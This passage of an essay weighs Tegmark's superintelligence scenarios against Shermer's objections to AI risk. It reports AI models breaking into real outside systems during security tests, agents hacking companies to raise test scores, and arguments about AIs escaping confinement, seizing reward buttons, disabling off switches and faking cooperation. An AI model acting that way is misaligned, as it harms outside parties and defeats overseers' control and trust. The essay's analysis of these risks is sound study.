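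| Self-destruction | Nobody | Humanity dies out by other means before building superintelligence |

The consultancy Innovation Vista groups Tegmark's scenarios by whether superintelligence coexists with people, never arrives, or replaces them. It puts the egalitarian utopia in the second group because nobody there has much incentive to build superintelligence.

The enslaved god scenario is the closest to the Omega story. People keep the AI confined and take the technology and wealth it produces, so the result depends on who those people are and whether they can keep it confined. Tegmark asks readers to imagine that a disease has killed everyone else over the age of five, and that a group of kindergarteners has locked them in a cell and asked for help rebuilding the world. Even a kind adult would try to get out, because passing instructions to small children through a door is a hopeless way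 to save them. A superintelligence with good goals might have the same reason to escape. If it were conscious, keeping it locked up might also be cruel.

A protector god tries to maximise human happiness, but it intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of controlling their own destiny, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. It therefore allows some suffering it could prevent, because people would notice if, for example, it cured every disease overnight. They would also be mistaken about their control over their lives, which would depend on the AI's restraint.

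The conquerors scenario applies the anthill analogy on a larger scale. The AI takes control, concludes that humans are a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources, and removes them by a method they don't understand. Fighting back, as people do in films, would require the two sides to have roughly similar abilities. The AI could do this without hating anyone, simply because it had a use for the planet's resources that didn't include people.

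The gatekeeper is a superintelligence whose goal is to prevent anyone from building another one while interfering as little as possible. People would still have helper robots slightly less intelligent than humans, and people could become cyborgs. They would otherwise govern themselves, but technological progress would stop permanently at that point, including progress that might have cured diseases or taken people to other stars. The gatekeeper would also have to keep its one goal indefinitely, so its makers would need to solve the hardest part of alignment before switching it on. If they managed that, they might reasonably consider giving it a broader goal.

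Tegmark offers these futures as choices to discuss and doesn't say which he expects. The study guide SuperSummary also notes that he presents none of them as the logical outcome of the present course. His chapter ends with a section called "What Do You Want?", and FLI invited readers to send in their answers. But even if most of humanity preferred the egalitarian utopia, a single company could produce an enslaved god without asking them, as the Omega Team did.

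## Shermer's objections and the replies to them

Without a record of the interview, nobody can say which of Tegmark's premises Shermer challenged, how Tegmark answered or whether Shermer conceded anything. Shermer set out his objections to the fear of AI in two pieces from 2017, a March column in *Scientific American*, *Apocalypse A.I.*, and a longer essay in *Skeptic*, *Why Artificial Intelligence is Not an Existential Threat*. The column came out five months before *Life 3.0*, so it can't be a response to the book. Shermer was answering Musk, Hawking, Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

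*Skeptic* ran Shermer's essay in the same issue as an opposing essay, *Why We Should Be Concerned About Artificial Superintelligence* by Matthew Graves. Graves worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In October 2017, the philosopher Émile Torres, who had written for Tegmark's institute, published a rebuttal in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*.

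### The record of failed predictions

Shermer ends his column by citing "the zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions". In the *Skeptic* essay he lists threats that people warned about earlier, including nuclear war, overpopulation, pandemics, asteroid strikes and nanotechnology. None of these has ended civilization, and he expects the warnings about AI to prove wrong too.

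A species will have a record of only failed extinction predictions right up until it dies out, however much danger it is in, because nobody would be left to count a correct one. The dinosaurs, whose extinction was a subject of the first Science Salon, had lasted more than 150 million years when the asteroid hit.

Survival is still some evidence of safety. Suppose half of all civilizations face a 0.1% chance of extinction each century, while the other half face a 10% chance. After ten centuries, about 99% of the safer civilizations would remain, but only 35% of the others. A surviving civilization would be nearly three times as likely to come from the safer half as from the other. But survival is evidence only about dangers that could have struck during those centuries. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so humanity's survival so far is very weak evidence that it would survive one.

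People also prevent some predicted disasters by acting on the warnings. Programmers repaired much code before the year 2000, so the quiet New Year doesn't show what would have happened if they had ignored the Y2K problem.

People who predict the end of the world have usually been far too confident, which is a good reason to distrust them. Musk's or Hawking's fear should therefore count for little without an argument behind it. Torres concedes that the risk from superintelligence could turn out to be over-hyped, but rightly objects that nobody knows enough to declare, as Shermer's title does, that AI is not an existential threat.

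### The chain of ifs

Shermer also borrows an argument from Alan Winfield, a professor of electrical engineering in Bristol, who considers an AI catastrophe improbable because every step in a sequence would have to happen. People would have to build a machine equal to a human. The machine would have to fully understand its own workings, make itself superintelligent and start to consume resources. People would then have to fail to shut it down.

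Graves accepts that a chain of claims can't be more likely than its least likely claim, and that vivid details make people forget this. He replies that he is predicting an outcome, not the particular way it comes about. Researchers might reach AGI through better algorithms, faster hardware or brain imaging, and if one of these fails, the others remain. Similarly, many different mistakes in specifying a machine's goals could bring it into conflict with people.

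Winfield's steps also depend on each other. For example, a machine that could do everything a human AI researcher does could probably learn how it works itself. Winfield also gives no probabilities. For all five steps together to have less than a 1% chance, they would need to average below about 40% each, given the steps before them. His argument is a good reply to people who are sure of disaster, but "improbable" could still mean 5%, a risk of crashing that few people would accept on a flight.

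### Gradual progress and time for fail-safes

In 2017 Shermer wrote that AI had developed much more slowly than predicted, which gave people time to build in checks at each stage. He quoted Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, who asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. He also mentioned DeepMind's work on an off switch, nicknamed the "big red button".

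The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker offers historical support for this view in his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. Death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their twentieth-century highs because governments and engineers learned from accident statistics. Pinker expects them to treat AI the same way, testing it before use and adjusting it constantly. This method requires accidents small enough to learn from, so Tegmark doubts it would work for superintelligence.

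Torres replies that AI differs from technologies such as cars because AI systems can create better AI systems. Torres also calculates that a computer simulation of a human brain could complete an eight-year doctorate in under five minutes. Pinker has a good answer to that, which is that people gain knowledge by testing explanations against reality, and a faster thinker still has to wait for the results. The wait would slow down a machine developing a cancer drug. It would matter less in AI research, where most experiments run on computers, although large training runs take time too.

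In 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked for this kind of feedback at Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the speed-up measured on benchmarks as 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

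AI is therefore already helping people build better AI, as Torres expected. A doubling of the pace is not an intelligence explosion, and people noticed it, but it leaves them less time. If a safeguard takes two years to develop, models may advance as much in that time as they previously would have in four, unless AI also speeds up the safety work.

The estimate is also uncertain. It falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models, and Lorica cautions that it may not apply to messier real-world work. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

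Recent forecasts count against Shermer's claim that AI arrives late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and the progress they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

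Some forecasters did expect AI to progress faster than it has. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, and raised that figure to about 75% in July. Even that pace is very fast. In 2017, Shermer could point to decades of disappointed hopes for AI, but nobody should now plan on AI being late. Todd's results don't show that progress will continue at this rate or that it will come in a sudden jump.

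Even a slow approach helps only if people use the time. Graves argues that engineers can rarely add security to a finished system at a reasonable cost. For example, the designers of the programming language C chose an easy way to handle text, and programmers had to patch many security holes as a result. He compares repairing a superintelligence to repairing a distant space probe, which engineers can do only while its antenna and update software still work. An off switch has the same weakness, because a system with instrumental goals might have a reason to disable it.

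Schmidt also assumed that people would recognise the danger when they saw it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Shermer's objection is a reason to expect some warning, but not to assume that people will agree on what it means or have a fail-safe ready.

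### The wish to dominate

Shermer takes his next objection from Pinker, who wrote in 2015 that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and argues that the goal is separate from the intelligence. Humans evolved through competition, so they reason with a desire to beat rivals and collect resources. An engineer doesn't have to give a machine those desires. Pinker suggests that AI might just as easily develop "along female lines", solving problems without wanting to dominate anyone.

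Tegmark agrees with much of this. He also separates intelligence from goals, and Torres notes that Tegmark counts the fear of evil machines among the main myths about AI. Torres compares the danger to a bulldozer with its throttle wedged open by a shoe. The bulldozer could wreck a city without having any feelings about its residents.

Graves adds that a machine without human aggression would probably also lack human empathy and fairness. It could still compete with people over resources, and Tegmark also argues that acquiring resources is an instrumental goal. Even a modest goal is hard to specify. Suppose a machine's only goal is to put one strawberry on a plate, and it tries to make success as likely as possible. It can always gain a little more certainty by taking over more computers to check that the strawberry is there.

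Pinker thinks such stories are self-refuting. They assume that people could be brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and that the machine could rewire brains but not understand a simple request. In his view, balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means are part of intelligence, rather than extras that an engineer might forget.

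This is a good objection to the scenario in which a superintelligence destroys the world through a misunderstanding. It doesn't apply to the machine in Tegmark's second alignment task, which understands people's goals but never adopts them. Pinker himself says that being smart is not the same as wanting something.

Events in 2026 also weakened his point about testing. In September, Anthropic published "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents", which covered four cases where its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake gave the models internet access. Anthropic judged that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

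Anthropic's explanation doesn't involve a wish to dominate, which fits Pinker's account of machine motives. But the models still caused the break-ins, as Torres would expect, and did so during testing. The incidents don't show that the models would resist being switched off or seek power for its own sake, and a break-in falls far short of human extinction. Pinker's argument works well against the robots in films, but Tegmark's case doesn't depend on robots like those.

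### Reward and punishment

Shermer's remaining objection comes from the science writer Michael Chorost, who argues that an AI can't want anything until it has feelings. Once it wants something, Chorost says, it will "live in a universe with rewards and punishments", and people can punish it for behaving badly. If he is right, an AI is harmless until it has feelings, and people can discipline it after that.

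Torres calls the claim about feelings perhaps the worst error in Shermer's essay. Torres points out that a word processor corrects spelling without emotions, and that a heat-seeking missile doesn't need them either.

The claim about punishment is more plausible, because engineers do train AI systems, such as the program that learned to make a stick figure walk, with rewards. Graves imagines a trainer who presses a reward button whenever the system pleases him. He wants it to care about pleasing him, but it has learned to get the button pressed instead. While the system is weak, its best strategy is to cooperate. If it becomes strong enough to take the button from him, it can get more reward by taking it. The OpenAI agents that hacked outside companies in July 2026 to improve their test scores did something similar on a small scale.

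Graves also points out that a trainer can reward only the examples he thinks of. A system trained on photographs may recognise cats in them perfectly, but nobody can tell from this whether it will count a cartoon cat as a cat. A system could behave well throughout its training and still have learned a different rule from the one its trainer intended.

Rewards can shape the behaviour of a system that people can supervise. Punishment also requires people to notice bad behaviour and be strong enough to respond, and they might be unable to do either with a superintelligence. Shermer's objection is therefore weakest for superintelligence, which worries Tegmark most.

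### Shermer's later view

Shermer kept inviting people who disagreed with him. When he interviewed Stuart Russell in 2020, they discussed Russell's reply to Pinker and to the technology writer Kevin Kelly, another sceptic about an AI apocalypse. Skeptic published a list of topics but no transcript, so it isn't clear whether Russell changed his mind about anything. In the book they discussed, Russell proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want. Such a machine would have a reason to accept correction, because a person reaching for the off switch may have information it lacks.

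After the 2023 pause letter, Shermer restated his position in *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia*, which *Skeptic* published in July 2024. "Protopia" is Kelly's word for a world that gets slightly better each year. Shermer's example is the car, which gradually gained seat belts, air bags and automatic braking without becoming a miracle or a disaster.

Shermer's conclusion had become a little more cautious by 2024. In 2017 he had stated in his title that AI was not an existential threat, but now he wrote that it was "very likely" not one. He also recommended a paper from the Center for AI Safety that discusses malicious use, competitive races, accidents inside organisations and "rogue AIs" that escape human control. He accepted that these risks deserved discussion but still rejected what he called apocalyptic rhetoric.

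Most of Shermer's seven reasons were familiar, including Pinker's argument about alpha males, Chorost's about punishments and Winfield's about ifs. He added that a machine capable of reasoning might reason its way to morality, as the philosopher Peter Singer thinks people can. That is possible, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that machines won't share human drives, since a machine that doesn't inherit people's desire for power may not inherit their concern for others either.

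Shermer also addressed the "treacherous turn", Bostrom's term for the moment when an AI that has seemed cooperative acts against people. He expected "road signs" that would give people time to intervene. Bostrom worries, however, that an AI might behave well because it is still too weak to get away with anything else, and that this would look the same as real cooperation.

Shermer rejected the precautionary principle, which he described as requiring sceptics to prove that a possible threat is harmless. He argued that nobody can prove something will never cause harm, that the demand creates needless alarm, and that a pause could delay life-saving drugs. The difficulty of proof is less of an obstacle, since regulators approve aircraft and medicines on good evidence of safety without requiring certainty. Whether a warning alarms people has no bearing on whether it is true. The possible delay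 to drugs is a serious concern, and supporters of a pause should weigh it.

Shermer discussed dystopia, utopia and protopia again with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, according to Skeptic. He has made no known statement about METR's estimate or the 2026 break-ins.
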